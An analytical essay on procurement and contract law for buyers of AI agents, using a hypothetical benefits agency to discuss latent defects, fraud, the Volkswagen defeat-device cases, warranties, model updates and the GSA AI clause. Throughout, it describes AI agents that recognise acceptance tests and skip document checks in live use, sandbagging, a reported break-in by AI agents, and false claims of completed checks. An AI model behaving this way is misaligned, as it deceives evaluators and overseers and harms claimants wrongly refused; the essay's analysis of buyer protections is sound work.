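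Most buyers will struggle to get the last two kinds of access. In July 2026, OpenAI agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Three researchers carried out the only outside investigation, working for six days at OpenAI's offices. According to Goyal and colleagues, the researchers could not query the main model involved, and OpenAI could remove any non-public information from their report. A benefits agency with a $4 million contract is unlikely to get better terms unless it negotiates them before signing.

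The agency might ask the seller to let an independent laboratory examine the weights and training records and report only its findings, which would protect the developer's secrets. If the developer refuses, the agency should still insist on complete logs from the first day of the pilot. These logs cost little to keep, and if a backdoor is well hidden, the first claim that triggers it may be the only evidence the agency ever gets.

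## When does hidden behaviour count as concealment by the seller?

If the agent checks documents more carefully when a claim looks like a test, the benefits agency will feel deceived and may want to accuse the seller of fraud. A defect is latent if a reasonable inspection would not have found it. Fraud depends instead on what people at the seller knew and what they told the buyer. An agent can mislead its testers without anyone at the seller knowing, so misleading test results do not by themselves prove fraud.

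### What changes if the agency proves fraud

If the agency proved fraud, it could reopen its acceptance even over a patent defect. In many legal systems it would also have more time to sue, and the seller could no longer rely on a disclaimer or a liability cap. But fraud is harder to prove than a defect, and proving it can make compensation harder to collect, because the seller's liability insurance usually excludes deliberate wrongdoing.

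Shea's *The Magic Keys* lists four grounds on which the government can reopen its acceptance of a federal purchase: latent defects, fraud, gross mistakes amounting to fraud, and warranty rights. In *Bar Ray*, a dispute over photographic trays, the Court of Claims said that to prove fraud, the government must show that the contractor misrepresented a material fact and intended to deceive, and that the government relied on the statement to its detriment. The court thought the gross mistake ground was meant to spare the government from proving intent. It also remarked that the inspector should have checked with the contracting officer instead of trusting the plant manager. The inspector's carelessness did not save the contractor, and neither did the fact that the rest of its management apparently learned of the failure only in 1956.

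A seller's written assurance can be the misrepresentation. Under *FAR Overhaul*, an officer may sometimes accept supplies on the contractor's certificate of conformance instead of inspecting them at source, for example if a defect would cause only small losses. A false certificate could also expose the seller to the False Claims Act, which lets the government recover three times its losses plus penalties. The Act also covers sellers who act in deliberate ignorance or reckless disregard of the truth, and it does not require an intent to defraud.

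Article 40 of the CISG, the international sales convention, is less demanding than a fraud rule. A seller can't rely on the buyer's late examination or late notice if the fault relates to facts the seller knew, or could not have been unaware of, and did not disclose. In *Beijing Light Automobile v Connell* (1998), a large industrial press broke more than three years after delivery. The seller, which had manufactured the press, had substituted a different locking plate and had not told the buyer how to install it safely. Arbitrators in Stockholm held that the seller had consciously disregarded obvious facts, so the convention's two-year limit did not protect it.

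Under German law, a seller is guilty of fraudulent silence if it knows of a defect or thinks one possible, expects that the buyer does not know of it and might refuse the deal if it did, and keeps quiet when good faith requires it to speak. The seller need not wish the buyer harm. Such a seller can't rely on an exclusion of liability or, between merchants, on the buyer's failure to complain in time. The regular limitation period also replaces the short one of two years, and normally runs for three years from the end of the year in which the buyer learned of the defect.

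The American Law Institute (ALI), a private body of judges, lawyers and scholars, wrote a rule specifically for software in 2009. Under section 3.05(b) of its principles, anyone who supplies software for money warrants that it has no hidden and material defect that the supplier knows about when handing it over. *ALI Principles of the Law of Software Contracts* (Hillman and O'Rourke, 2009), written by the rule's drafters, explains that a defect is hidden if it would not surface in any test that the customer ran or should have run, and material if the customer does not get substantially what it bargained for. The supplier must actually have known of the defect, so negligence in not knowing is not enough. A supplier that has received reports of a problem but has not had reasonable time to investigate them also does not breach the warranty.

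Software companies objected that they could not disclaim this warranty. Hillman and O'Rourke replied that a customer who reads "no assurances" understands that the supplier is promising nothing, but would not take the phrase to mean that the supplier knows the product is largely worthless. A supplier can protect itself by disclosing the defect. The principles cover access to software as well as copies, so they would suit a hosted agent, but they are not binding until a court adopts them.

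### Volkswagen's test mode

The best-known precedent for a product that detects when it is being tested is a Volkswagen diesel car. In January 2014 a German buyer paid a dealer €31,490 for a used Volkswagen Sharan with a diesel engine. The engine's software detected when the car was undergoing the standard European emissions test on a test bench, and switched to a mode that recirculated more exhaust gas to reduce nitrogen oxide emissions. In normal driving it used a mode with higher emissions. The car met the legal limit only in the test mode, and the regulator had approved the model on the basis of bench results.

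The buyer's contract was with the dealer, so he sued Volkswagen under a section of the German Civil Code on intentional harm that offends good morals. In *VI ZR 252/19* (2020), the Bundesgerichtshof, Germany's highest civil court, upheld most of his claim. Volkswagen had made a strategic decision to obtain approvals by deceiving the regulator and then to sell the cars to people who trusted those approvals. Buyers could not check the emissions themselves. The court held that Volkswagen's conduct was equivalent to deceiving them directly, whether or not it had told them anything about emissions.

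The deceit counted as the company's own because senior people knew of it. An engine technician had warned the head of development about the illegal practices in 2011, and the head of development had approved them. His post was important enough for the court to attribute his conduct to Volkswagen. The buyer also alleged that members of the management board had known, though as an outsider he could not show who had known what. Because he had good grounds for the allegation, Volkswagen had to explain what inquiries it had made and what they had revealed. It answered only that its investigation had so far found no evidence against any board member, and the court held that this was not enough. The burden of proof stayed with the buyer, but courts treat a party that fails to give such an explanation as admitting the allegation. This rule could help the benefits agency, because the record of who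 saw which test result will be in the seller's files.

Volkswagen had to refund €25,616, the price less €5,874 for the 52,229 kilometres the buyer had driven. A software update in 2017 had removed the test mode, but the claim still succeeded because the harm was buying a car he would not otherwise have bought. On that reasoning, an AI seller could not undo a fraud by correcting the agent after the agency discovered it.

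Buyers who relied on their sales contracts did not have to prove deceit. According to DW, Germany's Federal Court of Justice stated that a car can be assumed to have a material defect if it was delivered with an illegal defeat device, which weakens the emission controls in normal use. Volkswagen had argued that the cars still worked.

*Software in diesel vehicles which reduces the effectiveness of the emission control* (Court of Justice of the European Union, 2022) summarises the court's ruling on Volkswagen's replacement software. The new software kept emissions within the limits only when the outside temperature was between 15 and 33 °C. The German regulator had approved it, but the court held that it was in principle another illegal defeat device, because temperatures below 15 °C are normal in Europe. A car with this software did not conform to a consumer's contract, even though its approval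 was valid. The fault was not minor, even if the consumer would have bought the car knowing about it.

None of that depended on an intention to deceive. In a January 2021 decision about a Daimler diesel, the Bundesgerichtshof reasoned that temperature-dependent controls work the same way on the test bench and on the road, so fitting them is not equivalent to deceit unless people at the company knew they were illegal. A benefits agent that fails on foreign addresses resembles those controls, because it would also fail on them in a test. An agent that a developer trained to recognise the acceptance test resembles the original Volkswagen software. An agent that learned to recognise tests on its own is harder to classify, because it behaves like the Volkswagen software but nobody designed it to.

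### A deceptive model and an honest seller

Suppose nobody intended the agent to skip checks outside tests, but it learned to because its training penalised only the skipped checks that a monitor caught.

The agency can probably prove that the test gave a false picture, which is the first part of a fraud case. It could show, for example, that the agent skips the document check on 2 per cent of claims labelled as tests and 15 per cent of the others. But fraud also requires a person who knew the picture was false or was reckless about whether it was true. The model can't be that person, even if researchers have good reason to call it deceptive, because it is not a legal person. Courts look for a company's knowledge in the people who act for it. If nobody at the seller knew or was reckless, the agency can't prove fraud, even though the system had a latent defect.

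If the model falsely told caseworkers during the pilot that it had checked every document, the agency might argue that it spoke for the seller. In *Moffatt v Air Canada* (2024), a Canadian tribunal held an airline responsible for its chatbot's wrong advice about fares and rejected the suggestion that the chatbot was responsible for its own actions. But the tribunal found negligent misrepresentation, not fraud, so it did not have to find that anyone meant to deceive. A federal buyer therefore has a more promising argument under the exception for gross mistakes than under the one for fraud. The agency could argue that it accepted the agent because the seller presented a seriously misleading test result. The seller would answer that an error is not gross if experts could not have detected it either, and no board seems to have decided such a case.

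If someone at the seller did know, whether that person's knowledge counts as the seller's usually depends on their seniority. A head of development will usually be senior enough, while a junior engineer who noticed the gap and told nobody may not be. Some federal clauses settle this in advance. Shea quotes one for cost-reimbursement contracts that let the government demand free correction at any time for defects due to fraud, but only if the fraud was by a director, an officer, or a manager in charge of most of the business or an entire plant.

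The person who knew may also work for another company. A consultancy that resells a model does not automatically know what the developer's safety team knows. German courts have generally refused to hold Volkswagen's deceit against independent dealers, who knew no more about it than their customers did. If the developer of the benefits agent's model concealed the behaviour, the agency might have to sue the developer for deceit and the consultancy for an ordinary defect.

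The table applies these rules to what people at the seller might have known before 1 March. The defect may be latent in every row.

| Knowledge at the seller | Is it fraud or concealment? |
|---|---|
| A senior engineer trained the agent to recognise the test | Yes |
| A manager saw the 2 and 15 per cent results and told the agency that the test was representative | Yes |
| A manager saw those results and said nothing | Probably under German law, Article 40 or the ALI rule; elsewhere, if there was a duty to speak |
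| A manager suspected a gap and cancelled the comparison to avoid finding out | Possibly, as recklessness; not under the ALI rule |
| Staff knew only that models of this kind sometimes recognise tests | Probably not |
| Nobody suspected anything | No |

The fourth row shows a weakness in rules that require actual knowledge. A seller that runs the comparison may have to disclose the result, while one that never runs it can truthfully say that it did not know. Courts have limited this advantage. The Bundesgerichtshof held in 1992 that a contractor that divides work among many people must organise it so that someone can check the work for defects before handover. If the contractor fails to do so, and proper organisation would have revealed the defect, the customer gets the longer time limit for claims that applies when a contractor fraudulently stays silent about a defect. An AI seller with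 separate teams for training, testing and sales would do well to make sure that the testers' findings reach the people who deal with customers.

### Is it enough to know that such models recognise tests?

The agency can credibly dispute a seller's claim of complete ignorance, because researchers have published widely on models that can recognise tests, and a company that sells AI agents is very unlikely to have missed all of that work. The agency might argue that knowing of the general tendency is enough, even if the seller did not know exactly how it would appear.

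It could find some support in the Singapore Court of Appeal's *[2020] SGCA(I) 2* (2020), usually known as *Quoine v B2C2*. In 2017 a fault on Quoine's cryptocurrency exchange cut off part of its supply of market prices. The trading firm B2C2's program then sold one cryptocurrency for another at about 250 times the market rate, because its programmer had set an extreme price for when market data was missing. Quoine cancelled the trades. When B2C2 sued, Quoine argued that the traders on the other side had made a mistake and that B2C2 had known of it.

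Neither firm knew the trades were about to happen, because the programs made them automatically. The court therefore examined what the programmer knew when writing the program, and anything he or the person running it learned before the trades. It accepted that a programmer can't foresee the exact form of a future mistake, and held that knowing the type of mistake can be enough. But it defined the type narrowly, asking whether the programmer knew, or should have known, that only someone mistaken would ever accept the offer, and whether he was acting to take advantage of that. It found that B2C2's programmer had not been trying to take advantage of such a mistake, and Quoine lost.

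A similar test for the benefits agent would be whether the developer's staff knew that the agent would pass this kind of acceptance test only because it recognised the test, and whether they meant to profit from that. General awareness of the research would not be nearly enough, because a model can recognise a test and still behave the same way, and experiments on whether recognition changes behaviour have had mixed results. The staff in the second row of the table would probably meet the standard, even if they did not know which claimants would suffer.

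*Quoine* also fits AI models imperfectly. It concerned mistake, not fraud, and the programs were deterministic, meaning the same input always gave the same output. The court could trace the output back to the programmer because the program did only what he had told it to. Nobody writes out a trained model's responses in this way. *Non-Deterministic Artificial Intelligence Systems and the Future of the Law* discusses how Singapore's rules on mistake should treat such systems. For a language model, evidence about the people who trained and tested it, such as emails and test reports, is likely to be more useful than its outputs.

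The court's approach to timing is easier to apply here. If a tester discovers the gap on 20 February, the seller can't rely on having been ignorant when training ended. It still has more than a week to tell the agency before acceptance. Under the ALI principles, the deadline is the transfer of the software, so a discovery in April would come too late to create liability under section 3.05(b). Hiding the gap from a customer who asked about it could still be a new wrong.

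### Does a system card disclose the defect?

A developer that released a model after seeing signs of deception in its own tests would find it hard to claim it had no warning, so a buyer's lawyers would ask for the test reports first.

Suppose the developer also published a system card stating that the benefits agent's model "sometimes recognises evaluations, which may affect its behaviour". In October the seller might argue that this sentence disproves concealment and shows that the agency knowingly accepted the defect.

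A published warning is good evidence that the developer was not trying to hide the general problem. It does not excuse the developer for leaving out a specific result it had, because a true statement can still mislead. For example, a card would mislead if it reported "occasional" effects when the developer had measured a gap of 13 percentage points on document checks.

The argument about knowing acceptance is weaker. Communications of the ACM's *Principles of the Law of Software Contracts*, also by the ALI drafters, states that disclosure occurs when a reasonable user would understand "the existence and nature of the defect". The sentence in the card reveals a tendency, but not that the agent skips document checks or how often it does so. A caseworker who read it would not know what to look for. A card that gave the 2 and 15 per cent figures for a similar task would disclose the defect. An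 agency that read that card and accepted the system without reserving its rights would probably have no complaint.

The general warning may still hurt the agency, because the seller can argue that it gave the agency a reason to test unlabelled claims. If such a test would have revealed the gap, the defect may be patent. This argument is fair only if the card reached the agency. A warning on page 90 of a document on the developer's website is unlikely to reach an agency that bought from a consultancy and may not know which model it uses.

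Buyers often get much less than a system card. *Disclosure or Marketing?* (Kuehnert, Johnson and colleagues, 2026) examines 39 completed FactSheets, a 23-question form that American state and local governments ask AI vendors to fill in. Twenty-one of the forms gave no performance results, although 18 of those mentioned a measure such as accuracy without giving a number. One vendor reported "90% response accuracy based on internal testing" without describing the tests. On training data, 22 forms received the lowest possible score. Vendors did better at explaining what their products were for, where 16 forms received the top score.

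The interviews suggest that dishonesty was not the main cause. Vendors feared that competitors would obtain their answers through public records requests, and many saw the form as a chance to advertise. Those that had built on another company's model often could not answer because the developer had not given them the information. Such a blank answer is poor evidence of fraud. It also does not give the buyer knowledge of a defect, because it shows only that information is missing.

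The agency's response to the gap should depend partly on the law that governs the contract. In *Quoine* the Singapore court recalled *Smith v Hughes* (1871), in which a racehorse trainer bought new oats believing that they were old. Under the English rule, a seller who merely fails to correct such a belief has not committed fraud. An agency in a country that follows this rule needs to ask direct questions, because even a seller who is free to keep quiet may not lie. It could ask whether the seller or the developer has compared the agent's behaviour on labelled and unlabelled claims, what the results were, and who checked. If the seller refused to answer, the agency would at least know to test the point itself or demand a warranty.

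### Promises that a model does not detect tests

In a 2026 client alert, the law firm Reed Smith proposed contract terms for buyers of AI companies. Most of these terms would also suit the purchase of an AI system. The seller would state that it has not designed, trained or instructed any system to misrepresent its abilities or safety during an evaluation. It would also state that its models contain no hidden mechanisms, "whether intentionally embedded or emergent", that are designed or likely to detect tests and change behaviour in ways that undermine the results. Finally, it would confirm that it has searched for such behaviour in proportion to the risk, and has corrected or disclosed everything material it found.

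An honest seller can give the statement about its own conduct after questioning its staff. If the seller built on another company's model, it can answer only for its own training and instructions, unless that company gives it a matching promise. The seller can also describe its tests truthfully if it kept records.

A seller may believe that its agent has no emergent mechanism for changing its behaviour during tests, but stating this flatly would overclaim, because no one can currently know it. Leading models can often tell tests from real use, and a team of experts with access to the weights failed to identify which of five models were hiding their abilities.

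It may still be reasonable for the agency to ask for the promise, because a warranty can allocate a risk even when the seller doesn't know whether a defect exists. A seller that warrants a roof for ten years agrees to pay if it leaks, without claiming to know that it won't. The seller takes on a further risk if the contract words the promise as a statement of existing fact, because English and German courts can treat a false statement as fraudulent if the speaker made it without caring whether it was true. A seller that signs Reed Smith's wording without running any tests could therefore face a fraud claim over a latent defect it didn't know about.

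The parties can avoid this by separating the seller's promises about what it knows from its promises about how the agent will perform. The seller could state that it ran a specified comparison on 500 claims, give the results, and confirm that its named technical managers know of no other difference between test and live behaviour. It could then warrant that the agent's error rate on live claims will not exceed the rate in the acceptance test by more than an agreed margin, whether or not it could have known of a difference. The agency could enforce that warranty by measuring error rates, without proving why they differ or what anyone knew.

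Reed Smith also recommends giving the buyer the right to run its own adversarial tests before closing the deal. The contract would set out what happens if they reveal a problem, such as a deadline for repair, a lower price or a right to withdraw. The seller would have to list known anomalies, cases of reward hacking and unexplained behaviour, and the buyer could check that list against test logs and internal communications. For the benefits agency, access to those communications may be the most useful term, because they could show whether anyone knew of the behaviour before acceptance.

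Lawyers who negotiate such terms need to be careful with the word "sandbagging", which has two meanings. Reed Smith uses it when a company or an AI system conceals what the system can or can't do. In the older sense, used in company acquisitions, a buyer sandbags when it learns before closing that one of the seller's warranties is false, completes the purchase anyway and then claims compensation. Contracts often include a clause that allows or forbids this.

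A clause preserving warranty rights matters for an agency that has read the system card. In *Galli v Metz* (1992), a federal appeals court applying New York law held that if a seller discloses facts that would breach a warranty, and the buyer closes with full knowledge of them, the buyer can't later sue on that warranty unless it expressly preserves its rights. A vague sentence in the card about the system recognising evaluations would probably not give the agency full knowledge, but the seller would argue that it did. The agency can avoid the dispute with a term that keeps every warranty in force regardless of what the agency knew or could have read before acceptance. The seller will probably want an exception for the specific faults it has listed, which is reasonable if the list gives the size of each fault and the conditions in which it appears.

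## What does acceptance cover when the model keeps changing?

The agency's tests and the seller's warranties describe the system that the agency accepted on 1 March. If the seller hosts the model, the agency may be using a different one by summer. The seller or the developer can replace the weights, send some claims to another model or shut down the old model, and the agency may not notice. A latent defect must have existed at acceptance, so after each change the parties can disagree about which system had the defect and whether the agency ever accepted that system.

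### Updates, rerouting and retirement

An update can replace a model's weights under the same name, or change the filters and standing instructions around an unchanged model. A provider can also quantise a model, which means storing its weights less precisely to make it cheaper to run. This can change some answers. With rerouting, software chooses a model for each query and might send simple-looking claims to a smaller one. *The LLM Contract Clauses That Actually Matter* (2026), a post on the personal blog tianpan.co, claims that no other kind of software retires its core product every 12 to 18 months.

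Zava (2026) gives an example in *AI Contracts Need a Model Evaluation Window*. On 30 September 2026, Anthropic told developers it would retire one of its Claude Sonnet 4.5 models on 30 November, 61 days later. The model was then a year old, going by the date in its name.

If the benefits agent runs on that model and the agency discovers the wrongful refusals in mid-October, it has about six weeks to replay the failed claims on the accepted version, although it generally has six years to bring its legal claim. It should immediately tell the seller in writing to preserve that version. It should also run the comparison itself, because a consultancy that rents the model from a developer has no copy to preserve. The testing tools may disappear too. Zava notes that OpenAI had scheduled its own evaluation service to shut down on the same day in November.

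If the old model is no longer available, the agency can still search its files, as long as it has kept them. About 17 people a month apply with a pension, a disability and a period of residence abroad. If the accepted version wrongly refused 30 per cent of them, the March files should contain about five such refusals, all from before any update. Five old decisions are weaker evidence than 200 replays.

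### Repair, new delivery or substitution?

Sales law has no special category for model updates, so if the seller installs a new version, a court would probably ask what the contract allows and why the seller made the change.

If the agency had reported a fault and the new version corrects it, the update is a repair. The acceptance of 1 March stands, and the time limits that began then usually do too, though some legal systems pause or restart them during repairs. But the seller may have replaced the entire model to correct one fault, and a retrained model may answer any claim differently, including claims the fault did not affect.

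A contract can also promise new versions, as many subscriptions do. The June version is then a new delivery, and the agency should have a reasonable opportunity to inspect it before the law treats it as accepted. This reading helps when an update introduces a fault. If only the June version refuses people who have lived abroad, the agency could rely on the latent-defect exception for that delivery, because the June version already had the defect when the agency accepted it.

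If the contract names a particular model and the seller replaces it without permission, the agency has received something it didn't order. The buyer in *Standbuy* also received the wrong goods, in its case range finders, and lost its right to revoke acceptance by waiting too long. An agency whose hosted model is changed without notice is in a better position at first, because it can't inspect or reject a version it doesn't know about. Once it learns of the change, continued use may amount to acceptance, so it should object in writing even if it has to keep using the agent in the meantime.

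Hosted access can also be seen as a continuing service, with no product delivered. Federal acceptance of services covers "specific services rendered", so the certificate of 1 March would approve only the work done by then. The October refusals would be part of October's service, and the agency could demand that the seller decide those claims again without proving that anything was wrong in March. This argument is strong if the contract charges per claim and the agency has not already accepted October's work, for example by approving the invoice. The seller would answer that the purpose of the March test was to settle whether the service was good enough.

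A contract can avoid most of this argument by identifying the accepted version and specifying what happens when it changes. The seller might install urgent security fixes at once and let the agency test them afterwards, but give the agency time to test every other update first. Caseworkers have already decided the right answers to the 3,000 test claims, so they need to examine only those the new version answers differently. If 40 answers change, checking them at $20 each costs $800, compared with $60,000 for the first test.

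A fault that the 3,000 claims missed in March could stay hidden in every new version, because the repeated test has the same gaps as the first. The seller might also train later versions on test claims it has seen, so the agency should keep some test claims secret and add new ones from its recent files.

The agency could instead insist that the seller never change the model. That would preserve the evidence and the value of the original test, but it would also leave known faults and security weaknesses unfixed. If the seller only rents the model, it cannot comply once the developer retires it.

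### When the buyer changes the system

The agency may itself have changed the system. Under both the Uniform Commercial Code and the federal clause for commercial products, it must act on a defect before the condition of what it bought changes substantially, unless the defect caused the change. This rule protects a seller from having to take back goods that the buyer has altered or worn out, and it clearly applies to a machine that the buyer has cut in half.

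The agency can remove new instructions and tools and leave the model as it was. It therefore has a good argument that connecting its agent to a second database changes the model's use but not its condition. Fine-tuning, or further training on the buyer's own examples, is harder to classify because it produces different weights. Even so, a developer that offers fine-tuning on a hosted model normally keeps the original, and some methods produce only a small additional file, which the agency can delete. If the agency has overwritten its only local copy, the seller probably has another.

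If a court reads the rule according to its purpose, fine-tuning should seldom prevent revocation, because the seller can get back everything it delivered. A court that follows the wording more closely could disagree, since retrained weights are in a different condition from the ones the seller supplied. The agency should keep an unaltered copy if the licence allows it, and record every change to the instructions and tools.

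Under the EU's AI Act, a company that modifies a general-purpose model can take on a provider's legal duties. Orrick's *Downstream Modification of GPAIMs* (2025) puts the regulators' threshold for this at a third of the original computing power. A benefits agency's fine-tuning would use far less. But computing power is a poor guide to whether the model's behaviour has changed. In the British sandbagging experiment, training on a single worked example restored the hidden abilities of two models. In a contract dispute, it makes more sense to ask whether the buyer's training affected the behaviour the buyer is complaining about.

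The seller may have changed the model too. Read literally, the Code could bar the buyer from revoking acceptance because of an update the buyer never asked for. That would let a seller defeat the buyer's rights by installing an update, and a court would probably avoid such a result.

If revocation succeeds, the agency has little to return physically. It stops using the model, deletes its copies and gives up its access. The seller may ask for compensation for the seven months of use, as Volkswagen successfully did for the kilometres its customer had driven. If the parties had expected the $4 million agent to last five years, spreading the price evenly over that time would put seven months of use at about $467,000. The agency would answer that an agent that unlawfully refused disabled people was worth less.

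### The federal clause on changing models

The General Services Administration (GSA) buys goods and services for other US federal agencies. Since 19 October 2026, its contracts for AI have included a clause, GSAR 552.239-7001, with rules on models that change. GSA adopted the clause as a class deviation, a standing departure from its regulations, and formal rulemaking will follow. Contracting officers may add the clause to existing contracts, according to *GSA issued an AI acquisition policy for new contracts* (Will, 2026).

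According to the law firm Wiley Rein's *GSA Releases Final Language of AI Contract Clause*, the clause applies when the government buys a chatbot, an agent or another product in which a language model is a material feature, and the model receives or produces government data. By its own terms, the clause is deleted from the contract if the contractor uses the model only in its own internal systems. The clause would cover the benefits agent if a federal agency bought the agent through GSA. Where the clause applies, it overrides conflicting terms of service, including terms a user accepts by clicking a button.

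Before a contractor discontinues or replaces a model, it must make reasonable efforts to give the agency access to the successor and its documentation while the old model is still running. The minimum period is 30 calendar days for a major version and 15 for a minor one. Zava points out that "reasonable efforts" does not guarantee access. An agency that gets access can run the same claims through both versions, including any it suspects exposed a latent defect. This may be the agency's last chance to collect evidence of a defect in the old version.

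The contractor must also notify the government within seven calendar days of identifying a material change that makes the system's output more biased, weakens its guardrails or behavioural constraints, or lowers its performance or truthfulness. The notice must describe the change, its purpose, how the contractor evaluated it and any negative effects found.

The seven days run from when the contractor identifies the change, which may be long after users first received it. An update can also help most people and harm a few. Suppose an update raises the agent's accuracy from 97 to 98 per cent but doubles wrongful refusals, from 60 a year to 120, among people who have a pension and a disability and live abroad. The seller would see 10,000 fewer errors in a million claims and might honestly conclude that it had nothing to report.

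The agency therefore needs its own tests, and the clause lets it run automated assessments for bias, truthfulness, safety and anything else the government chooses. According to Zava, the agency can test the system as its staff use it, and the contractor must make best efforts to supply the tools for this. Testing this way is better than testing the bare model through a separate connection, because the results also reflect the standing instructions, filters and databases that affect real claims.

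For agents, the clause requires a summary of the system's intermediate steps, the model that handled each task and the sources searched, to the extent that the system performs and records these things. In a dispute, this summary could show that a rerouted claim never reached the accepted model. Zava suggests retrieving one during the pilot to see what is missing.

The government can suspend use of the model at any time. If it terminates the contract for cause, the contractor may also owe the cost of decommissioning the system, up to 25 per cent of the value of the affected order, or $1 million on a $4 million order. Taking the agent out of service and moving its data might cost that much, but the $6 million review of old decisions is probably not a decommissioning cost.

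When someone other than the contractor decides to retire the model, the contractor instead has to tell the agency within five business days of receiving the provider's notice and make best efforts to provide access to the successor as soon as it is available. With 61 days' notice from the developer, the agency would have about 54 days left, enough for a 30-day test and three weeks to act on the results. If the developer gave only 30 days' notice, the agency would have about 23 days.

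A deletion requirement could work against an agency with a latent-defect claim. When the contract ends, the contractor must permanently delete government data and anything it developed specially for the government, including fine-tuned weights and backups, unless the government directs otherwise in writing. This protects confidential information about claimants, but it may also destroy the version the agency needs for a replay. An agency that suspects a defect should therefore give the written direction before the contract ends.

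### How industry objections changed the clause

GSA published two drafts before the final clause. The March draft, *Basic Safeguarding of Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2026), already contained the 30-day and 15-day periods and the seven-day notice. It also made the contractor responsible for every outside provider's compliance and banned foreign AI systems. According to Crowell's *GSA Issues Proposed AI Contract Clause, Seeks Feedback* (2026), the June draft narrowed the scope and protected contractors from paying for decommissioning until they had received written notice of a failure and a chance to correct it.

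| Subject | March draft | June draft | Final clause |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scope | Contracts for AI capabilities | Contracts where a language model will process government data, with exceptions for common products and incidental use | Purchases where a language model is a material feature and handles government data |
| Truthful answers | Commercial efforts | The contractor must ensure them | Reasonable efforts |
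| Supervision of suppliers | Contractor responsible for their compliance | Due diligence in selecting and overseeing them | Best efforts to vet subcontractors |
| Suspension | Until the contractor resolves performance issues | Until the contractor resolves performance issues | At any time |
| Decommissioning costs | No cap | A percentage for the contracting officer to fill in | At most 25 per cent of the affected order |

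The June draft required contractors to give 30 days' notice before any planned material change to the model, as well as the seven-day notice of harmful changes. The Coalition for Common Sense in Government Procurement, a contractors' association, objected in its *Comments on Proposed GSA Clause, GSAR 552.239-7001* (2026) that most contractors only use other companies' models or build systems on them. It said these contractors cannot require the developer to give them advance notice, and often learn of a change only if the developer publishes release notes. It asked GSA to limit both duties to what a contractor knows or could reasonably discover.

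That is a fair description of an integrator's position, but the agency is even further from the developer and knows less. An integrator can at least choose a developer that announces its changes, or rerun a fixed set of claims every night and look for differences. The association also proposed that GSA negotiate terms directly with the leading developers it approves and list those companies for contractors to consider. This would put the duty on the companies that control the updates, though it might leave agencies with fewer models to choose from.

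The industry coalition also objected to the standard of truthfulness. It argued that no language model can guarantee truthful answers in all circumstances, and GSA settled on "reasonable efforts". Under an absolute promise, a false answer could itself be a failure to conform, but the final wording requires the agency to show that the contractor did not try hard enough in designing, training or configuring the model. An agency that needs a particular error rate must therefore state it elsewhere in the contract.

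Other groups wanted larger changes. The software industry association BSA (2026) asked GSA to limit the clause to model developers, and the contractors' group PSC (2026) wanted a phased start. Will (2026) reports in *'Hallelujah': Stakeholders react with praise and concern to GSA AI acquisitions clause* that Palantir asked GSA to withdraw the rule. The Alliance for Digital Innovation saw many improvements in the final text but thought parts of it could still discourage technology companies from selling to the government.

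### What the clause leaves to the ordinary rules

The March draft had no procedure for accepting or rejecting a successor model, and the final rules on notice, access and testing don't provide one. Suppose the agency uses its 30 days, finds that the successor refuses too many disabled people and tells the seller it doesn't want the new model. Whether the agency can keep the old model, reject the new one or get some of its money back depends on the rest of the contract. A claim over a latent defect in the original version also depends on the rest of the contract, since the agency must still prove its case under the ordinary inspection or commercial clause.

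The new rights may even make that harder. An agency that could test the production system at any time resembles the government in *Herley*, which had a metal-testing laboratory. The seller can argue that 30 days with the successor was a reasonable opportunity to inspect it, that continued use afterwards was acceptance, and that any fault the agency's benchmarks could have caught was patent. Under the commercial clause, which has no latent-defect test, the seller can argue that the time limit began when the agency should have run those benchmarks.

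The agency can reduce this risk by agreeing in advance which tests it will run on a successor and who must sign to accept it. The contract could also provide that silence does not count as acceptance. If a successor fails the tests, the contract could let the agency keep the old version or, if that version is no longer available, leave with a refund for the unused part of the term. An agency with no benchmarks of its own gains little from the time allowed for testing.

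### European rules for systems that change

Under European law, consumers have the clearest rights over updates. Suppose a claimant pays €10 a month for an app that uses AI to draft benefit applications. Under the Digital Content Directive, which has applied since 2022, the app must conform to the contract for as long as the subscription lasts, so the claimant does not have to show that a fault existed on the first day. If a fault appears during the subscription, the trader generally has to prove that the app conformed at that time. The trader must also supply the updates needed to keep the app in conformity.

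The trader can make changes beyond that only if the contract gives a valid reason for them, the claimant is clearly told, and there is no extra charge. If an update makes the app worse in more than a minor way, the trader must warn the claimant reasonably in advance, and the claimant can cancel free of charge within 30 days. The trader can avoid cancellation by letting the claimant keep the old version, provided it still conforms. The benefits agency would want similar protection, but the directive covers only people acting outside their trade or profession, so the agency would have to write such terms into its own contract.

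A group of procurement specialists working with the European Commission has published model AI contract clauses for public buyers, with a full version for high-risk systems and a lighter one for others. Under the 2025 edition, risk management continues after delivery, and the buyer has rights to documentation and audits. The clauses are voluntary and leave acceptance, payment and liability to the main contract, so adding them does not fix a poor acceptance term.

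The AI Act classes systems that help public authorities decide who is eligible for essential benefits as high-risk. Providers must collect and analyse data on how the systems perform throughout their lifetime, and public bodies that use them must watch for risks and report serious incidents. A substantial modification that the provider did not plan for in the original assessment requires a new assessment. This resembles a second acceptance test, except that the provider usually conducts it and the buyer has no say in the result.

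EU lawmakers agreed in 2026 to postpone these high-risk duties from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027 for systems of this kind. Systems that public authorities already use have until 2 August 2030, unless their design changes significantly first. Once the duties apply, providers and users must keep automatic logs for at least six months. That minimum is too short for a buyer whose system has a latent defect. Logs from 1 March could be gone by September, a month before the benefits agency discovered the refusals.

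Companies that build on another firm's model get some help learning about changes to it. Developers that sign the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI promise to update their documentation when the model changes materially, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of the Code of Practice*. They must normally give downstream companies the information they need within 14 days. A consultancy could use this information to warn its own customers, though only if its contracts require it to.

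The new Product Liability Directive, which applies to products placed on the market after 9 December 2026, is the strictest of these laws about updates. A manufacturer that can still supply updates remains responsible for defects they introduce and for failing to supply updates that safety requires. If an update substantially modifies a product, the directive treats the result as newly placed on the market, and a new ten-year liability period begins. Anyone else who substantially modifies a product outside the manufacturer's control becomes liable as a manufacturer. A benefits agency that extensively retrained its agent might therefore have to compensate people as if it had made the product.

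The directive covers few of the losses in the benefits case. It compensates people for death, injury, medically recognised psychological harm, damage to private property and the loss of private data. A disabled person who became clinically depressed after a wrongful refusal might have a claim, if the refusal caused the illness. The lost benefit payments are a purely financial loss, and neither that loss nor discrimination is enough for a claim on its own. The directive also doesn't cover the agency's review costs.

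| Rule | Whose losses it covers | Main right when the system changes |
|---|---|---|
| GSAR 552.239-7001 | The federal buyer's decommissioning costs, up to the cap | Notice, a period to test the successor, and suspension |
| Digital Content Directive | Consumers, through repair, a lower price or cancellation; national law governs damages | Continuing conformity, and free cancellation after a harmful change |
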